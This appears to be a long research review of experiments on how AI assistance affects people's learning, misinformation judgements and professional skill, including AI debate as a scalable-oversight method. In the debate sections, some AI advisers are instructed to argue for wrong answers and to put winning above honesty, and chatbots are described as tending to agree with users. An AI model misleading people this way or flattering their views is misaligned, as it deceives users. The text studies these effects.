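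Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but their data support a weaker claim. Each session also began with an unaided test, before participants used the chatbot. Accuracy on this test fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, a drop that could be due to chance (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The opening test is probably a better measure of lasting ability than the test at the end of the 40-minute session, when tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot could lower scores.

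A bigger problem is that the study had no group that did the same sessions without the chatbot, so we can't separate the chatbot's effect from boredom with the task or from harder items in the last session. Still, the study suggests that an assistant can correct four out of five mistakes without making people noticeably better at spotting the next fake.

The way the chatbot discussed the fake items also correlated with people's accuracy in the opening tests. Accuracy tended to be higher when the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) and lower when it gave away the answer at the start (−0.31) or compared the item with known facts (−0.40). But nobody assigned these styles, and the chatbot supported right answers and argued against wrong ones, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had a different kind of conversation.

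*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which people in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. They were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot that led them through five steps of checking before it gave a verdict, or to get a written explanation, links to sources, or no correction. Among the roughly 2,200 people in the main analysis, the chatbot group improved most at telling true claims from false ones. The improvement was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but neither of the other corrections had a significant effect on this ability. All three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false claims.

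A week later, participants judged claims without help. Relative to the control group, the chatbot group's accuracy had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale since the first session, while the links and explanation groups had barely changed. The chatbot group's decline was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). It was clearer in some separate analyses of India and Singapore, while the United States showed no consistent effect. However, a test found no differences between the countries, so there is little reason to think Americans respond differently.

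The pooled figures don't show that the chatbot left people worse off than no correction would have. In the first session, it put its users about 0.07 points ahead of the control group, so a relative decline of 0.10 would leave the two groups roughly level. India might be an exception, since the decline there also appeared on claims that the chatbot had never discussed. Either way, people don't seem to have kept the checking procedure that the chatbot walked them through, which is a reason to be cautious about the correlation with guiding questions in the smaller study.

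### Ten minutes of answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two and answered reading comprehension questions in the third. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given it the problems and solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After roughly ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a measure of giving up.

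| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fraction experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fraction experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. In that experiment, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could do that by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the control group lost its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its own. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The difference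 in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still a fairly large loss after ten minutes of help.

One likely cause is missed practice, as with the two students. People in the control group had worked through all the earlier problems themselves and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so some who lost the AI may have stopped trying. The researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

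In the second experiment, participants with AI also reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Not using the AI can't explain that lead, so they were presumably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, even though all the groups had similar scores on the easy opening test. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so these results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless or that asking for answers is harmful.

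Liu and colleagues warn that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable. That is plausible, but these comparisons are between whole groups, so they don't show whether the weaker participants lost more.

### When unaided scores rise

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they still scored 5.1 points higher on new questions, and the essays they wrote that day without AI were also clearer and more relevant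 to the question.

The two sets of results may differ because the AI took over different tasks. In the fraction experiments, it did exactly the work that the final problems tested. At Middlebury, it took over some of the writing, but the tests covered facts and concepts. Students with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, and they most often asked the AI to explain a concept. They therefore got less writing practice but more exposure to the tested material.

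Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and saw a similar pattern. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from designs that used it as a coach. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors rather than the chatbots that students normally use.

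One of the 13 assigned the kind of help at random, which makes it more informative than comparisons between people who chose hints and people who chose answers. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about a thousand high-school students in Turkey an ordinary version of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. According to Fan's summary, it raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores in a later unaided exam by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. Other students got a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, but this gain didn't carry over to the exam, where their scores were not detectably different from those of students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm that the ordinary version caused.

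The gains at Middlebury may not last much beyond a week, either. Fan describes an experiment in which 120 undergraduates studied with an unrestricted chatbot or in traditional ways. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

Within the Middlebury AI group, students who mainly asked for explanations kept their test gains a week later. Students who mainly had the AI write for them produced slightly better essays at first but lost that advantage once they had to write alone. Here too, the students chose how to use the AI, so the random assignment supports the overall gain but doesn't show that explanations caused it.

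### Who keeps the benefit

Contractor and Reyes found that the benefit tended to be larger for students with higher grades and admission test scores, which would widen the gap. But this finding is tentative, because dividing 211 students into four ability groups leaves only about 26 with AI and 26 without it in each group.

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 318 university students who were new to either game theory or Python programming. Two-thirds of the students, chosen at random, could use a GPT assistant while they studied, did an assignment and revised, but nobody could use it in the exam.

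The researchers used the chat logs to classify how students had worked on the assignment. Some copied the AI's answers or didn't use it. Others tried the problem first, questioned the AI's answer or corrected its mistakes, and these more active students did better in the exam. Students with more prior knowledge were also more likely to be active. In game theory, each step up a three-level scale of prior knowledge was associated with a 16-point higher chance of using the AI actively.

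Well-prepared students tend to do better in exams anyway, so testing whether AI widens the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared students requires comparing the AI group with the control group. In game theory, students in the AI group scored about 1.21 exam points more for each step up in prior knowledge. The researchers' estimates imply an advantage of about 1.18 points per step in the control group, which is practically the same. In Python, the advantage was larger with AI, at about 2.75 points compared with 1.70, but only 81 students took that course and the difference was not statistically significant. Comparisons by university ranking also suggested a wider gap but did not establish one.

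The study therefore provides evidence that well-prepared students use AI more actively, but weaker evidence that AI helps them more. The link between active use and exam scores is only a correlation, and active use accounted statistically for 14% to 32% of the score differences associated with students' backgrounds.

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which consultants gained a lot with AI and apparently nothing without it. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience, attempted tasks normally given to the firm's data scientists. Some were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT and trained in how to use it, while the others learned to use ordinary resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. On a scale based on data scientists' performance,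 the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Consultants in the ChatGPT group who already had some coding skills did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics.

Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and there was no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. Consultants had performed closer to the level of data scientists only while they used the tool. The control group had also spent the session working on the tasks, so the ChatGPT group at least doesn't seem to have learned less.

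The ChatGPT group did understand the tool less well than the control group. They were more overconfident about what it could do and worse at predicting which problems it could solve. For someone who can't check the code, knowing when the tool is likely to fail may be the only protection against a bad answer.

These experiments all gave people AI for hours at most, or for a few short sessions. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) studied three months of professional work. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly gave 90 of 133 American patent lawyers an AI writing tool, while the other 43 worked without one. Patent attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had AI scored their work.

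*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) found that an AI tool improved lawyers' patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90 days. The improvement looked larger among juniors, who had less than seven years' experience, than among seniors, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the end, all the lawyers corrected an existing patent draft without AI. Seniors who had used the tool for three months did better than seniors who hadn't, but juniors who had used it did no better, on average, than other juniors.

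The gap between juniors and seniors appeared to narrow with AI and widen without it, but the sample is too small to be sure of either. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every task. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that seniors gained 0.45 standard deviations on the unaided task and that only 24 juniors did that task, seven of them in the control group. By a rough calculation, the estimate for juniors could be off by about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, twice the seniors' gain, so the juniors may have learned as much as the seniors or got worse.

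The unaided task may also have favoured people who were used to AI, because the lawyers were correcting a draft written by an AI system. Seniors who had spent three months reviewing such text could have become better at catching its typical mistakes without becoming better patent lawyers in general. That skill would still be useful, since AI will presumably write more first drafts.

Scores varied more among juniors who had used AI than among those in the control group, which the average doesn't show. Fewer of the AI users got mediocre scores, and more got either good or poor ones. The researchers suggest that the tool was a springboard for some juniors and a cushion for others, but couldn't tell why. The control group had only seven people, so the difference in spread could also be due to chance.

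Autor warns young professionals about "the illusion of competence" in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*. The Middlebury students mostly avoided this illusion. Those who had used AI estimated fairly accurately how much it had raised their test scores, while non-users overestimated how much it would have helped. But the students gave these estimates after taking tests without AI, and a junior lawyer who uses AI for every draft rarely gets that kind of feedback.

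## Showing users both sides: experiments with AI debate

People who rarely find out about their mistakes might notice more of them if somebody argued the other side. In AI debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers to a question and the user decides which is right. Someone who starts with a false belief therefore always hears a case against it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the user decides whether to accept it.

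Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most later experiments share that aim, and many use a weaker AI model instead of a person to make the decision. Two recent studies are more useful for comparing informed and misinformed users because they recorded people's beliefs before the advisers began.

### How the two formats work

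Each participant in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates first judged whether a claim, such as the one about cloth masks, was true or false, and gave a confidence rating. In each of three rounds, one adviser argued that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the participant then questioned them or pointed out problems. After the third round, the participant judged the claim again. A session took about 11 minutes.

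A consultancy session also had three rounds, but with only one adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time. The adviser was GPT-4o, instructed to put winning above absolute honesty. In both formats, the advisers could cite misinformation websites as well as reliable sources, and participants had to judge the arguments without reading the sources.

An opposing AI debater could help a misinformed user even if the user knows little about the topic, because someone who can't find the weak point in a false claim may still recognise it when the opponent points it out. Hearing both cases also lets people compare the evidence, which makes a weak case easier to spot. The original proposal for AI debate rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

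Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried to separate these effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The advisers had read a short story, and the judge, a version of the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, had to answer a question about it using only their arguments and quotations.

| What the AI judge saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for a random side | 68% |
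| One adviser for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both advisers' cases together | 75% |
| A debate, in which the advisers could reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing a case for each answer. Replies added little, since the judge was as accurate after one-round debates, which had no replies, as after two-round ones. The advisers were small models that may have been poor at rebuttal. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used a more capable model and also found no significant difference between one round and three. If people respond the same way, showing them the best case for each answer might help nearly as much as a full debate.

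### Mainstream and sceptical participants

Half of Rahman and colleagues' 68 participants were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and doubted that vaccines and masks work. The study collected 448 sessions in each format.

| Format and group | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 points |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 points |
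| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 points |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 points |

Debate helped the mainstream and sceptical groups equally, so the gap between them stayed at about 2 points. With consultancy, the mainstream group went from leading by 4.1 points to trailing by 8.4.

The paper's abstract gives the benefit of debate as 15.2 points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences between final scores in debate and in consultancy, not gains from before the debate to after it. About half of the 15.2 points is there because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's scores. The sceptics started with a lower score in consultancy than in debate. Adjusting for this reduces debate's advantage for them from 4.7 points to 2.0, and even the 4.7 could be due to chance.

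Rahman and colleagues say that debate equalises the two groups while consultancy favours sceptics. But the groups were almost equal before the debates, so there was little to equalise. A test of whether the format affected the groups differently was also not significant (p = 0.13), so the sceptics' lead after consultancy may be due to chance.

### Who changed their answer

Participants' first answers to each claim show who was misinformed better than their outlook does. In consultancy, the adviser could be right or wrong and could agree or disagree with the participant's first answer. The table shows how often participants were right afterwards in each case.

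| First answer | Adviser | Mainstream, right after | Sceptical, right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, so agreed | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Wrong | Right, so disagreed | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Right | Wrong, so disagreed | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong, so agreed | 9.3% | 27.7% |

When the adviser disagreed with them, participants overall accepted about 75% of its correct arguments and 51% of its wrong ones, compared with 34% and 20% in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. Participants in the pooled data mostly saw a brief recommendation, whereas participants in this experiment argued with a persistent adviser for three rounds. That probably explains much of the increase in both corrective and harmful switches.

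The two groups differed most when the adviser was wrong and the participant was right. Mainstream participants then gave up their correct answer 60.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for sceptics. Sceptics may be warier of advisers, since they also accepted slightly fewer corrections, and wariness helps when half the advice is wrong. But these figures come from 76 and 64 sessions, many by the same people, so the difference may not appear in a larger study.

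Some participants also changed their minds even though their adviser had agreed with them. When the participant and the adviser were both wrong at first, the participant ended up right 19% of the time. Three rounds of questioning can apparently expose a weak argument even without an opponent.

The published percentages imply that people corrected 74 of 165 wrong first answers (45%) after a debate and 79 of 173 (46%) after consultancy. Debate's advantage came from people who started out right, who gave up 15% of their correct answers after a debate and 31% after consultancy.

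Debate also didn't do better with the people who best fit the definition of misinformed, those who were wrong and at least 70% confident. It corrected 33.3% of them and consultancy corrected 41.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Calibration improved with debate. The average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the participants' average after consultancy. Mainstream participants who stayed wrong became 20.0 points more confident after consultancy and 9.9 points after debate.

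The comparison between formats has a serious weakness, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to them. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of the 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This group was no doubt better than average at weighing arguments, and had also had practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the whole group's before consultancy, but that doesn't show how well they would handle an adviser who was trying to mislead them.

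### Correct and erroneous beliefs about technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the practice problem by having each person judge only one session. The experiment had 507 participants and five versions, and all the advisers were Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes.

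Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government funded research into such flights but gave up because they weren't viable. The advisers argued about the specific statements, and participants then chose between them again.

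Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The appendix divides both groups by their general belief.

| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, erroneous belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
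| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, erroneous belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Debate reduced the gap between people with correct and erroneous general beliefs from 41.7 points to 25.8. Both groups improved, but the group with erroneous beliefs improved more. After consultancy, the gap was about the same as before, at 24 points. This is the most direct evidence so far that debate helps misinformed users catch up, but it depends on a handful of people. In the erroneous group, 13 people switched to the right answer and two switched away from it. None of the changes within a group remained significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

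Chance may also have exaggerated the improvement. The two erroneous groups answered the same kinds of question, but one started at 20.0% and the other at 37.5%. If the debate group had an unusually bad start, regression to the mean would have raised its score anyway, and the study had no group that simply answered twice. By a rough calculation, the overall final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could also differ by chance alone.

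Even after the debate, most people with a mistaken general belief still chose the wrong specific statement, and their average confidence rose from 61 to 70 out of 100. Confidence rose more with consultancy, from 57 to 73 across the whole group, while accuracy fell. However, people in consultancy could question their adviser, while those in the debate group read a finished transcript, and taking part in a conversation may itself make people more confident.

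Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main debate group, which suggests that the debates may have changed people's understanding of the whole topic. But their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

### What debate protects

The two studies used different topics, advisers and participants, but they show a similar pattern when we count switches according to people's first answers.

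| Study and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate mainly stopped people from abandoning correct answers. It did not correct a larger share of mistakes than consultancy in either study. It improved discrimination because people were better at resisting a false case when they could also hear the true one.

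Consultancy closes more of the gap between users who are informed and misinformed about a single question than debate does. In Rahman and colleagues' study, this gap fell from 100 points to about 40 after debate and about 23 after consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' study, it fell to about 54 after debate and 15 after consultancy. Much of the extra narrowing occurred because consultancy led many informed users to give up correct beliefs.

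### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. They sorted participants into groups of three after the experiment and took each group's majority answer. Majority answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Voting doesn't help everyone, though. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If each has a 44% chance, the majority is right only 41% of the time. So a 26-point gap between individuals like those in the debate experiment becomes a 37-point gap when each votes with similar people. In the study, groups in which most people had a correct general belief reached 83.3% accuracy by majority vote after the debate, while groups in which most had an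 erroneous one reached 41.7%. A misinformed user would gain more from joining a well-informed group than from voting with people who share the same mistaken belief.

Discussing the debates made people more confident but not more accurate. In one version of the experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked about it in small online groups for up to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Accuracy among people with erroneous general beliefs stayed at 48%. In another version, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

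### AI models in place of misinformed users

Testing debate on AI models told to hold false beliefs would be much cheaper. Carro and colleagues did this by writing a correct or false general belief into each model's instructions. The table shows how often the models chose the right specific statement before and after reading a debate.

| Model | Correct belief | Erroneous belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
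| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 → 94 points |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 72 → 68 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 93 → 92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 → 80 points |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been given, which widened the gap, although the changes for Claude could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth whether its given belief was correct or erroneous. Consultancy instead narrowed the gap for Claude from 81 points to 54. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had been given a correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had been given an erroneous one.

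These models were role-playing under instructions to answer authentically from an assigned belief and ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been balancing conflicting instructions rather than revising a belief. Real people with mistaken beliefs improved by 24 points, more than any of these models.

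Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these simulated participants were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated. But they agreed with the person they imitated only 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without an assigned background. Like the simulated patients in the medical experiment, they seem to predict real people's judgments poorly.

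### Debate or an ordinary assistant

Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because its adviser is wrong half the time, unlike the ordinary chatbot a person might use instead of debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a participant in consultancy, since they hear only one side. But ordinary assistants are right far more than half the time on most factual questions.

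Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose users who start out 63% accurate get a single adviser that is right 90% of the time, and respond to its right and wrong arguments as the consultancy participants did. It would correct about 69% of their mistakes and talk them out of about 14% of their right answers, leaving them about 80% accurate, compared with 70.1% for participants after debate. By the same calculation, a single adviser has to be right only about 70% of the time to match debate. The estimate assumes that the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on questions the user gets wrong. If advisers and users share misconceptions, a single adviser would help less than this.

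Kenton and colleagues compared the formats more directly by letting the AI adviser choose which answer to argue for. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. When the adviser was wrong, adding an opponent made the AI judge much more likely to catch the error. When the adviser was right, the opponent made the judge somewhat less accurate. On questions about a text that only the advisers had read, the single adviser gave better results overall. These were AI judges from 2024, but the trade-off should apply to people too, because an opponent helps only when the adviser is wrong.

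Ordinary chatbots also tend to agree with the view the user has expressed, which strengthens the case for debate. In the 225 consultancy sessions where Rahman and colleagues' adviser happened to agree with the participant's first answer, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. These advisers corrected 19% of mistakes, compared with 45% in the debates. So debate should help misinformed users more than an assistant that agrees with everybody, but less than an accurate assistant that contradicts them.

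On a settled question, debate also gives the false answer a skilled advocate that never concedes. In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, an adviser pointed out that the Concorde had carried passengers at supersonic speed. Its opponent insisted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers the Concorde would probably reject this, but someone who only vaguely knows of such aircraft might start to doubt that they existed. Giving both sides equal time may also make users think experts are divided when they aren't. An assistant could instead present the best case for each answer and then say which one the evidence supports, but neither study tested this.

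## Other design choices: independent judgement, level of explanation and training

People who watch an AI debate still have to decide which adviser to believe. Other designs take that decision away from the user, change how the assistant explains its answer, or try to make the user a more careful judge. Most research on these designs doesn't separate informed from misinformed users, but some studies compare stronger and weaker performers.

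### Separate judgements

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, that doesn't rely on people's ability to tell good advice from bad. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without advice. Because the AI isn't given anyone's opinion, it can't echo one. The random examples in the number-rule experiment had a similar advantage.

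Berger and colleagues estimated the tree's accuracy from ten existing datasets in which nobody had used it. They combined the AI's answer to each case with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people and calculated how often the result would have been right. The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the five studies that tested the same people with and without advice, it beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate third of people, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the most accurate third.

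The advice formula shows why weaker performers should gain more. In the tree, the second person in effect decides whether to accept the AI's answer when it contradicts the first person's. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. People who received its advice directly did so in 34% and 20%. With the tree's rates and an AI that is right 77% of the time, a user who starts at 60% accuracy reaches 74.6%, compared with 67.7% with advice. A user who starts at 80% reaches 81.2%, about the same as with advice. The tree therefore narrows the gap between these users from 20 points to 6.6, while advice narrows it to 13.8.

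Much of this improvement comes from the second person's ability. Low performers did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when the second person was a high performer, but one point worse when it was another low performer. High performers paired with low performers did 2.9 points worse than with advice. Berger and colleagues suggest that hospitals could let trainees judge every case first and ask senior doctors to settle the disagreements.

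The main drawback is the extra labour. The tree needed a second person in 20% of cases when expert doctors examined growths in the bowel, and in 49% of cases when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Ordinary AI advice needs only one person per case, so some of the tree's advantage comes from using more people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also makes a comparison less favourable to the tree, against a majority vote of three people without AI. Across six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

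When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than AI advice and about 17 points less accurate than people working alone. One reason is that people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, so the second person often makes the same mistake. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody else looks at the case. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. By these figures, the AI has to be right only about 53% of the time for the tree to do better than advice on average, but a patient whose scan the AI misreads is worse off with the tree.

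A shared false belief would cause the same problem. If half the staff of a clinic believe a myth about a vaccine, the second person has an even chance of believing it too. Also, the tree corrects only the decision, so a misinformed user could go on believing the myth.

### Whether luck exaggerates the gains for low performers

Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy and then used the same unaided answers as the first step of the tree. This could exaggerate the difference between low and high performers, as a similar overlap did in the radiology data.

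Suppose everybody has a 70% chance of judging any case correctly, and each person judges ten cases. By luck alone, the lowest-scoring third will average about 54% and the highest-scoring third about 85%. The tree corrects more wrong first answers than advice does, whether they came from bad luck or lack of skill. At the pooled rates, it would therefore appear to beat advice by about 9 points for the lowest third and 3 points for the middle third, and to do about 2 points worse than advice for the highest third. That pattern is even steeper than the real one, although everybody in the example is equally skilled. The tree really would correct mistakes in the lowest third, but that group would have no more to gain from it next time than anybody else.

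The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained over AI advice in each real dataset, which gives some idea of how much luck matters.

| Dataset | Cases per person | Low performers | Middle | High performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | about 21 | +11.5 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Deepfake videos | about 10 | +8.4 | +4.0 | +0.9 |
| Skin cancer, answers revised after advice | 24 | +4.9 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
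| Skin cancer, images diagnosed again with AI | about 14 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +8.4 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 504 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 504 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The pattern is steepest for rearrest and deepfakes, where people judged few cases and then revised their first answers. Luck may also explain why the pattern is reversed in one of the skin cancer studies. The dermatologists in that study diagnosed the same images a second time, with AI, so an unlucky first round would have lowered their score in the tree but not their score with advice. Luck would then make the tree look worse for low performers and better for high performers.

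The colonoscopy results are the most trustworthy in this respect. Each person judged 504 cases, and luck typically moves a score by about 2 points over that many, compared with about 15 points over ten. Low performers still gained more than high performers, but by under 4 points among experts and under 1 point among non-experts. Each third also contained only three or four doctors. So the tree probably helps weaker performers more, but by less than the headline figures of 8 and 1.9 points suggest. Split sampling, as in the radiology study, would give a better estimate.

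### Explaining the answer

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right may still see whether the reasons for it make sense. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

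That is a large improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad, but other kinds of explanation have done less. Berger and colleagues examined 16 versions of AI advice with explanations, many of which just highlighted words or parts of an image, and found no consistent improvement in this ability. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It was less accurate in three, all about fake hotel reviews, where the people settling disagreements were right only 51% of the time when working alone.

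Explanations may also affect experts and novices differently. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made lay people rely too heavily on the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes. So explanations could narrow the gap when the AI is right and widen it when the AI is wrong, as the AI's suggestions did in the mammography experiment.

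### Arguments pitched at the user's level

An explanation may also fail because it is too simple or too difficult for the reader. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested this as part of three experiments on common financial misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. American adults with full-time jobs rated their agreement with ten such statements from −100 to 100. Most participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o about the statement they agreed with most strongly. The chatbot's instructions included finance professors' reasons for rejecting that statement.

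In the first experiment, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement the same person had also discussed. The reduction lasted at least ten days. On average, people moved towards the middle of the scale rather than to outright disagreement, so afterwards many of them were probably uninformed rather than informed. People who considered themselves less financially sophisticated than average changed their beliefs by about 23 points more than those who considered themselves more sophisticated, and they also found the chatbot more credible.

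The third experiment varied how sophisticated the chatbot's arguments were. Belief fell by 54.4 points among people whose chatbot matched their own level. More sophisticated arguments worked about as well, but simpler ones reduced belief by 28.7 points less. People who received the simpler arguments also rated the chatbot as less competent and less convincing. If this is right, a chatbot that keeps everything simple will correct beginners but not experienced investors who are attached to a misconception, and an assistant that is unsure of someone's level should use more sophisticated arguments.

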